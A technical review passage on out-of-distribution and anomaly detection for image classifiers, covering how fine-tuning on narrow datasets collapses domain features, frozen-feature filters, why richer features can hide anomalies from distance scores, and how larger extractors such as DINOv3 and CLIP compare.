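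A classifier that often confuses the known classes may also be poor at recognising a new one. In the follow-up study, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified colon tissue and satellite images with over 99% accuracy, but reached only 79% on kidney tissue, 67% on rocks and 53% on food. Clothing doesn't fit this pattern, since accuracy was 98% but there was hardly any gain in detection.

Detection performance also depends on which classes are withheld. For the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with MSP on colon tissue, Yang and colleagues report an in-domain FPR95 of 59.1%, plus or minus 36.1 points across the five selections of withheld classes, so a hospital can't use the average to predict how well its detector would find a particular missing tissue.

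### Why would fine-tuning harm out-of-domain detection?

Fine-tuning on a broad dataset such as CIFAR-100 helped Fort and colleagues' detector. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses on narrow datasets to "domain feature collapse". Every image in a colon dataset is a stained microscope image, so recognising this doesn't help a network tell one tissue from another. Training it to classify tissues therefore doesn't require it to keep this information, even though the information would help identify a chest X-ray as out-of-distribution. The classes in ImageNet or CIFAR come from many fields, so features that separate the classes also carry some information about the field.

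Their theorem has the same form as the label-blindness theorem, with the roles of the two parts changed. An image consists of domain features *x*<sub>d</sub>, which identify the field, and independent class features *x*<sub>y</sub>, which determine the label *y*. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y)$$

and the conclusion is that *I*(*x*<sub>d</sub>; *z*) = 0. The proof goes as follows:

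1. The network computes *z* from the image without any randomness, so *I*(*x*; *z*) equals the entropy of *z*, the total number of bits it takes to describe *z*.
2. Every representation good enough to predict the labels contains all the available information about them. The second term of the loss is therefore the same for all such representations, and the one with the lowest entropy wins.
3. A representation built only from domain features can't predict the labels, so it is ruled out.
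4. A representation that uses class features and also keeps something about the domain needs extra bits, so it has a higher loss.
5. Only a representation built from class features alone is left.

If a dataset has four equally common tissue types, two bits are enough to record the type. A representation that also recorded an unrelated property, present in half the images, would need three bits. Both representations predict the label perfectly, but the loss favours the two-bit one.

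Two other studies give the idea some indirect support. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) found a similar loss in language models. Frozen models detected text from another domain almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0% in most cases, but distance-based detection got worse during fine-tuning even as classification accuracy rose. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probes on ten datasets in which familiar classes change in appearance. Fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate on ID data and 7% less accurate on the changed images. This result concerns classification rather than detection, but it also suggests that fine-tuning on one dataset can damage features that are useful on other data.

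### Is the information lost, or does the detector fail to use it?

The proof has a gap when applied to the X-ray example. In step 4, extra information requires extra bits only if it varies. Among colon slides, the answer to "is this a microscope image?" is always yes. Its entropy is zero, so recording it takes no bits, and the loss is the same whether the network keeps or removes it. The proof explicitly excludes zero-entropy variables. A calculation over colon slides also doesn't determine what the network will do with an X-ray it has never processed.

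In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues partly explain this by analysing a linear model trained with weight decay. Any weight on a property unrelated to the labels adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution ignores that property. A new image that differs from a familiar one only in that property therefore gets the same features. However, a fine-tuned network is not linear, and it starts with pretrained features that limited training may not erase.

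The experiments don't settle the question either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the information in the features from detection results rather than measuring it directly. Fano's inequality implies that if a detector separates colon slides from X-rays, its features must contain information that distinguishes them, but if it fails, the information may be missing or the score may not use it.

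Their own results include clear cases of the second kind. With kidney tissue as the ID data, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an out-of-domain FPR95 of 76.6% with MSP and 3.8% with the Mahalanobis score. Both scores came from the same network, so its features had kept most of the information needed to recognise other fields. With colon tissue as the ID data, the figures were 53.0% and 12.5%.

The abstract gives 53% as the result for handwritten digits on the colon dataset, but this is the average over all eight out-of-domain sets. The figure for digits was 38.2%. The separate results also make a complete loss of information unlikely:

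| OOD data, with colon tissue as ID | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Scenes | 36.9% | 6.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 38.2% | 27.7% |
| Street numbers | 63.5% | 15.6% |
| Textures | 96.1% | 13.2% |

If fine-tuning had removed all the information that shows an image comes from another field, MSP should have done badly on X-rays too, unless the X-rays happened to differ in the class features.

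Measurements of the feature space point to compression rather than complete loss. Yang and colleagues calculate its effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the features vary:

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the total variance in direction *i*. If the variance is spread equally over five directions, the effective rank is five. In the fine-tuned ResNet-50, whose features have 2,048 dimensions, it was 5.2 for six colon classes, 5.3 for five kidney classes and 65.3 for 67 kinds of food. The network had therefore squeezed nearly all the variation into about as many directions as there were classes.

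Some signal remained outside those directions. In 28 of 30 tests on the six datasets with this strong compression, out-of-domain images had more of their feature vector there than ID images did. That would help explain the advantage of the Mahalanobis score, which magnifies differences in directions where ID images vary little, whereas MSP depends on a last layer that makes little use of those directions.

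The amount of compression is also a poor predictor of which datasets will have trouble. The features for rocks had an effective rank of 308 with only five classes, so they were hardly compressed. Yet the ResNet-50's out-of-domain FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score was 44.2%, far worse than on the heavily compressed kidney images. In the DINOv2 comparison, the largest losses came on rocks, yoga poses, butterflies, food and waste. These datasets are mostly ordinary photographs, as are many of the out-of-domain images. Fine-tuning on them may leave features that still respond to other photographs in familiar ways, regardless of what happens to the information about the field.

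### Do the features contain the new classes?

For withheld classes too, the information needed to detect them may be missing from the features, or present but unused. It seems to be missing in an example from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a small ResNet on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as the OOD data. The network did not need to tell cats from dogs for that task, and the two overlapped heavily in its feature space. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%.

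To estimate how much of a detector's error comes from information missing from the features, Li and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, then test it on new images from each. Like the classifier that Fort and colleagues trained on frozen features, it shows whether the features could support detection. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as a lower limit for every feature-based method, but the limit applies only to linear separation, and a more flexible classifier might do better. The rest of a detector's error comes from the score, which may, for instance, give weight to attributes unrelated to class.

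Balachandran ran a similar check on networks fine-tuned to classify scanned documents, each trained without one document type. The check measured how a network's features change when parts of it are switched off. With scientific documents withheld, a linear classifier given the labels used these measurements to separate them from the known types with an AUROC of 95.9%. A Mahalanobis score on the same measurements, fitted only to ID documents, reached 81.8%. The difference was larger in a test on newsgroup posts with a group about Macintosh hardware withheld. The classifier with labels scored 88.2%, and the detectors without them scored between 51% and 60%. Across 19 such tests, the classifier with labels scored between 87% and 100%, and no detector without labels matched it.

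These networks were fine-tuned on documents and text, so the results don't carry over directly to a frozen image network, but they do show that a detector can be close to guessing even when its features contain a good deal of information about the new class. In results from Yang and colleagues' group, frozen DINOv2 features reached an AUROC of 81.4% on withheld plant diseases and 78.4% on withheld clothing. These results don't support a claim as strong as theirs, that DINOv2 fails on withheld classes because self-supervised features have no structure that separates classes. The choice of detection score also made a large difference on colon tissue, where FPR95 was 67.4% with kNN in the first study and 100% with Mahalanobis in the second.

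Training a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features, using labelled images of the withheld tissues, would show how much of the problem comes from the features. If the classifier could identify those tissues, outlier exposure could help a laboratory detect the new tissues it expects to encounter.

### Filtering with frozen features first

Since frozen features are good at recognising other fields and fine-tuned ones are usually better on new classes, Yang and colleagues use both in turn. Their domain filter works in four steps:

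1. Compute frozen DINOv2 features for all the training images.
2. Find each training image's kNN distance to the others, with *k* = 50, and set a threshold that 99% of them fall below.
3. Flag any test image whose distance is above the threshold.
4. Pass the remaining images to a second detector, which uses the fine-tuned features.

The table shows how the filter changed FPR95 for three detectors on the fine-tuned ResNet-50, again averaged over ten datasets. Each cell gives the value without the filter, then with it.

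| Second detector | Withheld classes | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 64.4 → 64.3% | 25.8 → 2.5% |
| ReAct | 71.9 → 72.3% | 47.7 → 4.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 → 60.0% | 16.2 → 11.8% |

With kNN as the second detector, the filter improved out-of-domain detection for every dataset and every choice of withheld classes. The gain was smaller with the Mahalanobis score, which is odd because the first stage is the same in all three rows. The difference may come from how the software merges the two scores.

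DINOv2's training collection is so large that it may already contain most of the out-of-domain images. Yang and colleagues therefore included chest X-rays, a medical field they considered unfamiliar to DINOv2. With colon tissue as the ID data and ReAct as the second detector, the filter cut FPR95 on X-rays from 41.0% to 0.4%.

The filter worked badly on rocks. With kNN as the second detector, it reduced out-of-domain FPR95 only from 61.8% to 52.5%, although frozen features alone achieved 6.6%. It did badly because some training images lie far from the others and push the threshold up. Most of the rock images are close-ups, but some show whole rock formations, and one in the marble class shows a kitchen countertop. The follow-up study also had only about 1,200 rock images for training, so the dozen most unusual ones determine where a 99% threshold falls.

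Catching 95% of the out-of-domain images with the frozen features means also flagging 6.6% of ordinary rock images. The filter is set to flag only about 1%, so too many out-of-domain images get through, and the second detector has to find them with features that are bad at this. Lowering the threshold so that 98% of training images fall below it reduced FPR95 from 52.5% to 27.9%, but caused more false alarms. On the other ten datasets, the same change made little difference, but raising the threshold to 99.9% increased average FPR95 from 2.5% to 7.7%. Anyone using the filter should therefore check the training images with the largest distances before setting the threshold.

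The first stage can't help detect withheld classes because the filter is designed to let through colon tissue, including new types. Every combination in the table still flags at least 60% of ordinary images when set to catch 95% of images from the new classes.

### Changing the fine-tuning instead

The filter needs a second network at test time. Yang and colleagues try to get the same benefit from one network by using frozen DINOv2 as a teacher during fine-tuning. They take DINOv2's features for each training image and remove the directions that separate the class averages. What remains describes other properties, such as style and texture. The network being trained must classify the image and also predict this remainder, *u*, from its own features *z*:

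$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}+\lambda\,\big[1-\cos(h(z),u)\big]$$

Here *h* is a small extra network that makes the prediction, and λ sets how much the prediction counts. Neither DINOv2 nor *h* is needed after training.

Across eight datasets, including one of rocks, this method lowered the ResNet-50's out-of-domain FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score from 25.6% to 13.9%. Frozen DINOv2 features had 1.1% with the same score, so the method closed just under half of the gap. Classification accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved, though it fell by four points on yoga poses. When the network being trained was also a DINOv2 model, out-of-domain FPR95 fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%, perhaps because a copy of the teacher has little to learn from it.

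A simpler change is to train the new last layer first, with everything else frozen, and only then fine-tune the whole network. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* attributes part of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning to this layer, which usually starts with random weights. While it is still learning, its errors also alter the pretrained layers below. Training it first gave 10% higher accuracy on changed images than ordinary fine-tuning. This precaution takes little extra work, but the evidence for it concerns accuracy on familiar classes rather than detection of new ones.

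The teacher method also helped with withheld classes, lowering the ResNet-50's FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score from 70.1% to 59.1%. A laboratory using it would still have to check more than half of its ordinary slides by hand to catch 95% of the slides showing new tissue types. Yang and colleagues call in-domain detection in narrow fields "largely unsolved".

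## Can richer features make some anomalies harder to find?

Frozen features can contain the information needed to detect an anomaly even if the detector doesn't use it. In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) argue that richer features can make this problem worse for detectors that have only normal examples and treat anything far from them as anomalous. These detectors count every difference between images, so attributes unrelated to the anomaly add noise to the score, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation.

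They give the example of an explorer looking for unusual stones in a mine. If the explorer compares only hardness, an exceptionally hard stone is easy to find. If the explorer also compares size, weight and a hundred other properties, ordinary variation in those properties can hide the hard stone.

A small medical dataset shows the same effect. It has eight measurements per patient, such as age and glucose level, and the task is to detect diabetes using only healthy patients as normal examples. Reiss and colleagues added the measurements one at a time, most relevant first, and applied a kNN score. Detection improved up to the fourth measurement and got worse with each one after that. Someone with no examples of diabetes could not have ranked the measurements this way or known where to stop.

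### A model with one useful attribute

Reiss and colleagues analyse the problem with a toy model. Each normal example has *d* independent attributes, and each attribute follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Anomalies are the same except that their first attribute is shifted by Δ. The novelty score is the squared distance from the centre of the normal data:

$$s(x)=\lVert x\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i^2$$

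In this model, the score is also the squared Mahalanobis distance, because all the attributes have the same variance and none are correlated. The detection rate is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal examples that it flags. The derivation has five steps:

1. The square of a standard Gaussian variable has mean 1 and variance 2. The score of a normal example therefore has mean *d* and variance 2*d*, and is roughly Gaussian when *d* is large.
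2. In an anomaly, the square of the shifted attribute has mean 1 + Δ² and variance 2 + 4Δ². The total score therefore has mean *d* + Δ² and variance 2*d* + 4Δ².
3. Set the threshold at *d* + *y*√(2*d*), where *y* determines the false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, *y* is 1.645.
4. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the detection rate is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2-y\sqrt{2d}}{\sqrt{2d+4\Delta^2}}\right)$$

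5. When *d* is large, 4Δ² is negligible next to 2*d*, so this is close to Φ(Δ²/√(2*d*) − *y*). The false-alarm rate is Φ(−*y*), and the gap between the two is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\cdot\frac{e^{-y^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The shift always adds Δ² to the average score, but the random variation around that average grows with the square root of *d*. The gap therefore shrinks as 1/√*d*, and four times as many attributes halve it. (One formula in the paper gives the anomalies' mean score as 2*d* + Δ². This is a slip, and the integral that follows it uses the correct value, *d* + Δ².)

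The table shows the detection rate for a shift of three standard deviations (Δ = 3) at a 5% false-alarm rate. The Gaussian approximation is poor for small *d*, so the first two rows use the exact distribution.

| Number of attributes | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 2,048 | 7% |

A ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features. With that many attributes, the detector is barely better than flagging 5% of all examples at random. Bringing the detection rate back to 85% would require a shift of about 13 standard deviations.

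### Unusual cars and faces

Reiss and colleagues then tested real feature extractors on computer-generated cars and on photographs of posed faces and celebrities. In each experiment, the normal images shared one value of an attribute, such as a happy expression, and varied in other ways. Images with any other value were anomalies. They repeated this with three normal values for each attribute and averaged the results.

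They applied DN2, the kNN detector, to frozen features from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on the same features, using both normal images and labelled anomalies. The table gives each method's AUROC.

| Images | Unusual attribute | kNN score | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Camera height | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| Cars | Direction of view | 89.2% | 98.0% |
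| Cars | Model of car | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Posed faces | Head angle | 98.2% | 100% |
| Posed faces | Identity | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Posed faces | Expression | 57.2% | 82.3% |
| Celebrities | Hair colour | 56.9% | 84.5% |
| Celebrities | Hairstyle | 54.4% | 81.6% |
| Celebrities | Beard style | 57.6% | 91.5% |

The kNN score detected an unfamiliar person almost perfectly but an unfamiliar expression only slightly better than chance. The linear classifier's 82.3% shows that the features contain information about expression. The classifier can weight the directions that separate expressions and ignore the rest, while the kNN score uses every direction. If all the training images show happy faces, the nearest neighbours of an angry face may well be happy photographs of the same person, because the similarity in identity outweighs the difference in expression.

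The classifier had trained on labelled examples of the anomalies, so a detector trained only on normal images can't be expected to match its 82.3%. Even that score is well short of 100%, so some of the information about expression may be missing from the features altogether. Reiss and colleagues attribute the uneven results to ImageNet pretraining, which favours an object's category over attributes such as facial expression.

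Adapting the features to the normal images did not help much either. PANDA and the mean-shifted contrastive loss, which both improved on frozen features for CIFAR-10, scored 57.2% and 56.7% on expressions. Neither method could determine from the normal images that expression was the attribute that mattered.

These experiments show that a distance score can miss information, but they don't directly test whether adding features makes it miss more. A ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO has four times as many features as the ResNet-18, yet its kNN score on expressions was slightly higher, at 60.0%. The number of features alone therefore doesn't predict performance. This result doesn't refute the toy model, because the two networks were also trained differently.

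### Telling the detector what matters

If irrelevant attributes are the problem, training a detector on the relevant attribute should improve it. Reiss and colleagues tested this using normal images with several values of an attribute, such as expression, and treated a withheld value as anomalous. They fine-tuned a pretrained network to classify the normal images by that attribute, then applied the kNN score. They repeated the experiment with labels for a different attribute.

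| Unusual attribute | No guidance (DN2) | Labels for the right attribute | Labels for a wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 58.5% | 69.1% | 55.6% (direction of view) |
| Direction of view | 82.4% | 84.1% | 70.3% (model of car) |
| Model of car | 87.9% | 96.8% | 67.1% (direction of view) |
| Head angle | 97.7% | 100% | 99.8% (expression) |
| Identity | 97.5% | 99.9% | 72.8% (head angle) |
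| Expression | 54.7% | 70.8% | 55.3% (identity) |
| Hair colour | 50.1% | 58.6% | 54.2% (beard style) |
| Hairstyle | 51.4% | 55.5% | 52.4% (hair colour) |
| Beard style | 61.0% | 71.7% | 64.9% (hairstyle) |

Labels for the right attribute helped in all nine cases. Labels for a wrong attribute always gave a lower score than labels for the right one, and in four cases they did worse than no guidance. The largest loss was on identity, where AUROC fell from 97.5% to 72.8% after the network learned to classify head angle. Classifying head angle doesn't require information about who is in the picture, so fine-tuning may have weakened that information.

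Labelling every normal image takes work. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (Yun, Ha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labels with text. It uses CLIP, which maps images and text into the same feature space. To make the detector focus on hair colour, the user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a person with brown hair" and similar ones for other colours. The method computes the differences between the descriptions' feature vectors, finds the main directions among those differences, and keeps only the part of each image's features that lies along those directions. It then applies a kNN score.

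Yun and colleagues trained on photographs of blond celebrities without glasses. Guidance raised AUROC for detecting other hair colours from 83.3% to 95.0%, and for detecting glasses from 83.0% to 98.1%. In another test, the normal images were waterbirds on water. Guidance about the kind of bird raised AUROC for detecting land birds from 82.3% to 95.6%, while guidance about the background lowered it to 59.5%.

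The number of directions kept mattered in much the same way as in the diabetes example. For glasses, AUROC was 65.9% with two directions, 98.1% with six and 89.7% with 64. Too few directions leave out part of the relevant attribute, and too many bring in irrelevant attributes. The reported results for glasses and hair colour use the number of directions that worked best on the test images, which a user couldn't identify without labelled anomalies. However, 64 directions still did better than no guidance on both attributes.

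A user may not know what an anomaly will look like but may know what to ignore, such as which scanner produced a slide. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red PANDA*, designed a method for this case. They tested it on photographs and sketches of shoes, with slippers as the anomaly. The training set had sandals only as sketches and boots only as photographs, but the detector was supposed to accept both kinds of shoe in either format. DN2 scored 50.0%, no better than chance.

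Cohen and colleagues labelled each training image as a photograph or a sketch and fine-tuned the network by contrastive learning. They pushed each image apart only from others of the same format, so recording the format in the features didn't help with the task. They also required the features to contain enough information for a second network to reconstruct the image when given its format. The method raised AUROC to 78.1%.

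Removing one irrelevant attribute doesn't always help so much. When Yun and colleagues made their detector ignore the background in the bird pictures, AUROC rose only from 82.3% to 84.8%. They suggest that real photographs vary in many other ways too. Similarly, removing one irrelevant attribute out of 2,048 in the toy model hardly changes the noise.

Knowledge of the task can also guide the choice of features. Hoshen describes a detector for security video that uses only the type of object, its speed and people's poses, because the anomalies in the standard datasets involve those attributes. Hoshen concludes that no single set of features can suit every anomaly-detection task, and that the best set is the smallest one that includes the unusual attribute.

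### Novelty as a break with what the training images share

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a reason to be more optimistic about distance scores. They define an image as novel if it lacks a property that all the training images share. For example, if every training image shows a white pentagon on a black background, with the same orientation but different positions, then a rotated pentagon is novel but a pentagon in a new position isn't.

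They call a property that stays constant across the training images an invariant. In practice few properties are exactly constant, so they look for functions *g<sub>k</sub>* of the features *z* that stay as close to zero as possible on the training images. The novelty score measures how strongly a test image departs from these:

$$s^2(x)=\sum_k\frac{g_k(z)^2}{e_k}$$

Here *e<sub>k</sub>* is the average of *g<sub>k</sub>*² over the training images. If a property barely varies among them, *e<sub>k</sub>* is small, and even a small deviation in it adds a lot to the score. When each *g<sub>k</sub>* is a linear function plus a constant, the score is exactly the squared Mahalanobis distance to the average training image. The theory therefore gives a reason for the Mahalanobis score to work well on frozen features.

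Doorenbos and colleagues tested this on four pairs of datasets by computing the score from only some of the directions in feature space. Performance levelled off once the directions covered about 3% of the variance when they started with the lowest-variance directions, but only after more than 80% when they started with the highest-variance ones. Rippel and colleagues had found the same pattern for manufacturing defects.

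Feature directions with little variance can help detect OOD images even when they are nearly useless for classification. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a classifier was 94.1% accurate with the nine directions of greatest variance and 20.5% accurate with the other 503, yet OOD images still stood out in directions of low variance. Janiak and colleagues found that a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K also detected OOD images mainly through low-variance directions, but the pattern is not universal, as the number of directions needed differed greatly between networks.

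Doorenbos and colleagues also compared detectors in 73 experiments grouped into five tasks. With the same ResNet-101, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 86.5% over the five tasks and DN2 averaged 77.5%. About four-fifths of that difference came from a single experiment, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and street numbers as the OOD data, where the Mahalanobis detector scored 94.3% and DN2 scored 57.4%. Averaged over the 73 experiments, the Mahalanobis detector led by only 2.7 points (86.8% to 84.1%).

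The Mahalanobis detector also combined features from several layers, while DN2 used only the last. A follow-up paper, *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024), reports a kNN score that combines three layers. It averaged 86.2% over the same five tasks, close to the Mahalanobis detector's 86.5%. Most of the original advantage therefore seems to come from combining several layers, not from the Mahalanobis distance.

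The follow-up also shows that linear functions can miss some invariants. If the training examples lie on a circle, their distance from its centre is an invariant, but no linear function of their coordinates is one. The Mahalanobis score would rate the empty centre as the most normal point. On six tabular datasets, the Mahalanobis score averaged 82.9%, kNN 91.4%, and a method that learns non-linear invariants 93.5%. On image features, learning non-linear invariants raised the average only from 86.5% to 87.2%, which suggests that the invariants in pretrained features are roughly linear.

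### Does the Mahalanobis score solve the problem?

Reiss and colleagues reply to Doorenbos and colleagues in one sentence, arguing that the problem remains even with a Mahalanobis score. The detector in their toy model uses the Mahalanobis distance with the exact mean and covariance, and still fails when *d* is large. Simulations in *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) support the point, since irrelevant variables masked the outliers even though the Mahalanobis distance used the true mean and covariance.

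However, the toy model assumes that all attributes are independent and have the same variance. The features then vary equally in every direction, so there are no nearly constant directions to make anomalies stand out in the Mahalanobis score. Real features vary far more in some directions than in others, and a small change to the model shows how much this can matter.

Suppose 2,047 attributes have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 0.01. An anomaly shifts that last attribute by 0.2. The plain squared distance from the centre rises by 0.04, which is too small to notice against random variation of about 64. The Mahalanobis distance measures the same shift as 20 standard deviations and adds 400 to the score, so it would catch almost every such anomaly at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

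This advantage depends on a good estimate of the small variance, and it can disappear when detectors add a constant to stabilise the covariance matrix, as they often do. In this example, adding 0.01 would raise the last attribute's variance from 0.0001 to 0.0101, so the shift would add only about 4 to the score instead of 400. Yang and colleagues prove that a Euclidean kNN score fails when ID and OOD images differ only in low-variance directions. They argue that a Mahalanobis score regularised this way can fail too, but they don't claim that every score would.

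Correlations between features matter as well. In their tests on manufacturing defects, Rippel and colleagues also tried rescaling each feature by its standard deviation. At the network level where the Mahalanobis score did best, this raised the AUROC of the plain distance only from 82.9% to 85.1%. The full Mahalanobis score, which also accounts for correlations, reached 96.7%. The most informative directions were therefore probably combinations of features, which the toy model cannot represent because it treats attributes as independent.

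The toy model also assumes that an anomaly changes only one attribute. If an anomaly shifted 20 of the 2,048 attributes by three standard deviations each, the detection rate would be about 86%, much the same as when the affected attribute is the only one. Richer features can therefore improve detection if enough of the extra features also respond to the anomaly, but they make it worse when they mostly add unrelated variation.

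Reiss and colleagues used only kNN scores in their face experiments, so it is still unknown whether a Mahalanobis score would detect the unusual expressions. That would depend on whether expression changes the features along directions in which the normal faces barely vary.

The two groups also disagree about what a detector without labels should find. Doorenbos and colleagues hold that a property that varies among the training images can't define novelty. They therefore left the test with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD out of their benchmark, arguing that a collection already containing cats, dogs and cars gives no reason to reject another kind of object. By the same reasoning, an unfamiliar expression is novel if all the training faces are happy, but not necessarily if they already show several expressions. Unlabelled colon slides with several tissue types are ambiguous in the same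 way, because the images alone don't show whether another tissue type should be flagged.

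## Do larger or differently trained extractors remove the limits?

A detector can miss a new class because the extractor's features don't capture what distinguishes it from the known classes, or because irrelevant features obscure that difference. A larger network trained on more images might fix the first problem, since it is more likely to learn features for unusual details. It might not fix the second, and the extra detail could make it worse. CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are useful test cases because each learned from at least a hundred times as many images as ImageNet-1K contains.

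### What the newer extractors learn

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that output vectors of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it between the image and other captions. This trains the image network to represent what captions tend to mention. Details that captions usually leave out help little with this matching, so training does less to preserve them.

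DINOv2 learns from 142 million images without captions or labels. It trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output of a second copy, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, which favors features that change little between views. Some patches of the student's image are blank, and the student must also reproduce the teacher's output for those patches, which favors features that capture local detail.

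DINOv3 applies the same student-teacher method to about 1.7 billion images. It adds Gram anchoring to keep patch features from deteriorating during long training. This method keeps the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. According to *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), DINOv3's training produces both a vector for the whole image and patch features that differ clearly across the image.

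### Model size and detection without labels

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil tested small (21 million weights), base (86 million) and large (about 300 million) versions of frozen DINOv3. Their simpler score, which uses no class labels, is a Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all the training features. This is essentially the background distance that scored only 53% in the test by Ren and colleagues.

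The second score, ReSCOPED, comes from a small extra network trained on the frozen features. The network estimates *g*(*z*), the direction and rate at which the log density of the features rises fastest, and the detector computes

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert g(z)\rVert^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla g(z)}$$

If the features followed a standard Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions, *g*(*z*) would be −*z* and the denominator would be *d*, so *T* would be ‖*z*‖²/*d*, which is close to 1 for a typical image. Real features aren't Gaussian, so the detector flags images whose values of *T* are rare among the training images.

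The table gives the AUROC of both scores. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes.

| Test | Score | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ReSCOPED | 86.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 against street numbers | Mahalanobis | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 against street numbers | ReSCOPED | 99.4% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
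| ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ReSCOPED | 61.7% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-200 against NINCO | Mahalanobis | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet-200 against NINCO | ReSCOPED | 61.2% | 83.8% | 91.0% |

Near-OOD detection improved greatly with network size. All three networks use the same pretraining data, so extra images can't explain the improvement. Image sharpness probably can't explain the CIFAR results either, because the researchers shrank every image in those tests to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging it. But detection of street numbers got slightly worse as the network grew.

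Barkley and colleagues report an average of 99.0% for the base version over nine pairs of datasets, but a supervised vision transformer of the same size averages 97.8% over the same pairs. These averages are a poor measure of the benefit of newer pretraining because six of the nine pairs use street numbers or faces as the ID data, and every base-sized network they tested reached at least 99.6% on those with the Mahalanobis score. On the hardest pair, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the supervised network scored 86.9%, the original DINO 89.5%, DINOv3 92.3% and DINOv2 95.2%, so the newest network, DINOv3, was not the best.

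Far OOD detection can still be difficult with a very large extractor. In *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026), linear probes on a still larger DINOv3 separated CIFAR-100 from street numbers less well than they separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The detection score was MSP, which depends on the probe's confidence on ID images, and high confidence is harder to achieve with 100 classes than with ten.

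### DINOv2 and CLIP on ImageNet-1K

In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared six frozen vision transformers of the same size, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. They used a kNN score for the self-supervised networks and the best of four scores for each CLIP-style network. DINOv2 still did best by a wide margin, with an FPR95 of 29.3% averaged over iNaturalist plants, SUN and Places scenes, and Textures, compared with 54.2% for SigCLIP, one of the CLIP variants. The researchers suggest that learning to fill in hidden patches helps DINOv2 keep the details that distinguish similar classes, while CLIP doesn't need those details to learn from captions.

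Some images in these four test sets contain ID objects, so even a perfect detector would have an average FPR95 of about 21%, which leaves less room for improvement than the full 29.3%. This estimate uses the shares of such images that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in Places, Textures and the iNaturalist plants, and assumes that SUN has none.

Zhao and colleagues also report an FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 on two sets meant to be harder, ImageNet-O and NINCO. ImageNet-O contains ID objects, so even a perfect detector would get about that score. The result is hard to reconcile with the 90.8% AUROC that the large DINOv3 reached on NINCO, so it deserves little weight until someone repeats the test.

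Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of the four main test sets. The researchers attribute this to the number of classes, because the network has to learn many complicated boundaries at once from limited training data. To address this, they divide the classes into groups of similar ones and train a separate copy of the network's last block for each group.

Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) report more favourable results for CLIP in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They tested 25 frozen extractors, scoring each image by its similarity to the nearest training image. CLIP networks that classified the ID data better also detected OOD images better, with an R² of at least 0.92 on each of four benchmarks. When ImageNet was the ID data, the largest CLIP network, which has 1.8 billion weights and was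 trained on two billion images, detected OOD images better than networks trained on ImageNet's labels.

CLIP's advantage disappeared once the detector could use labels. With a linear probe and the energy score, the largest CLIP network scored 90.4% on NINCO, while a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with about 88 million weights, scored 95.4%. Part of the smaller network's lead may come from the overlap between ImageNet-21K and NINCO's classes.

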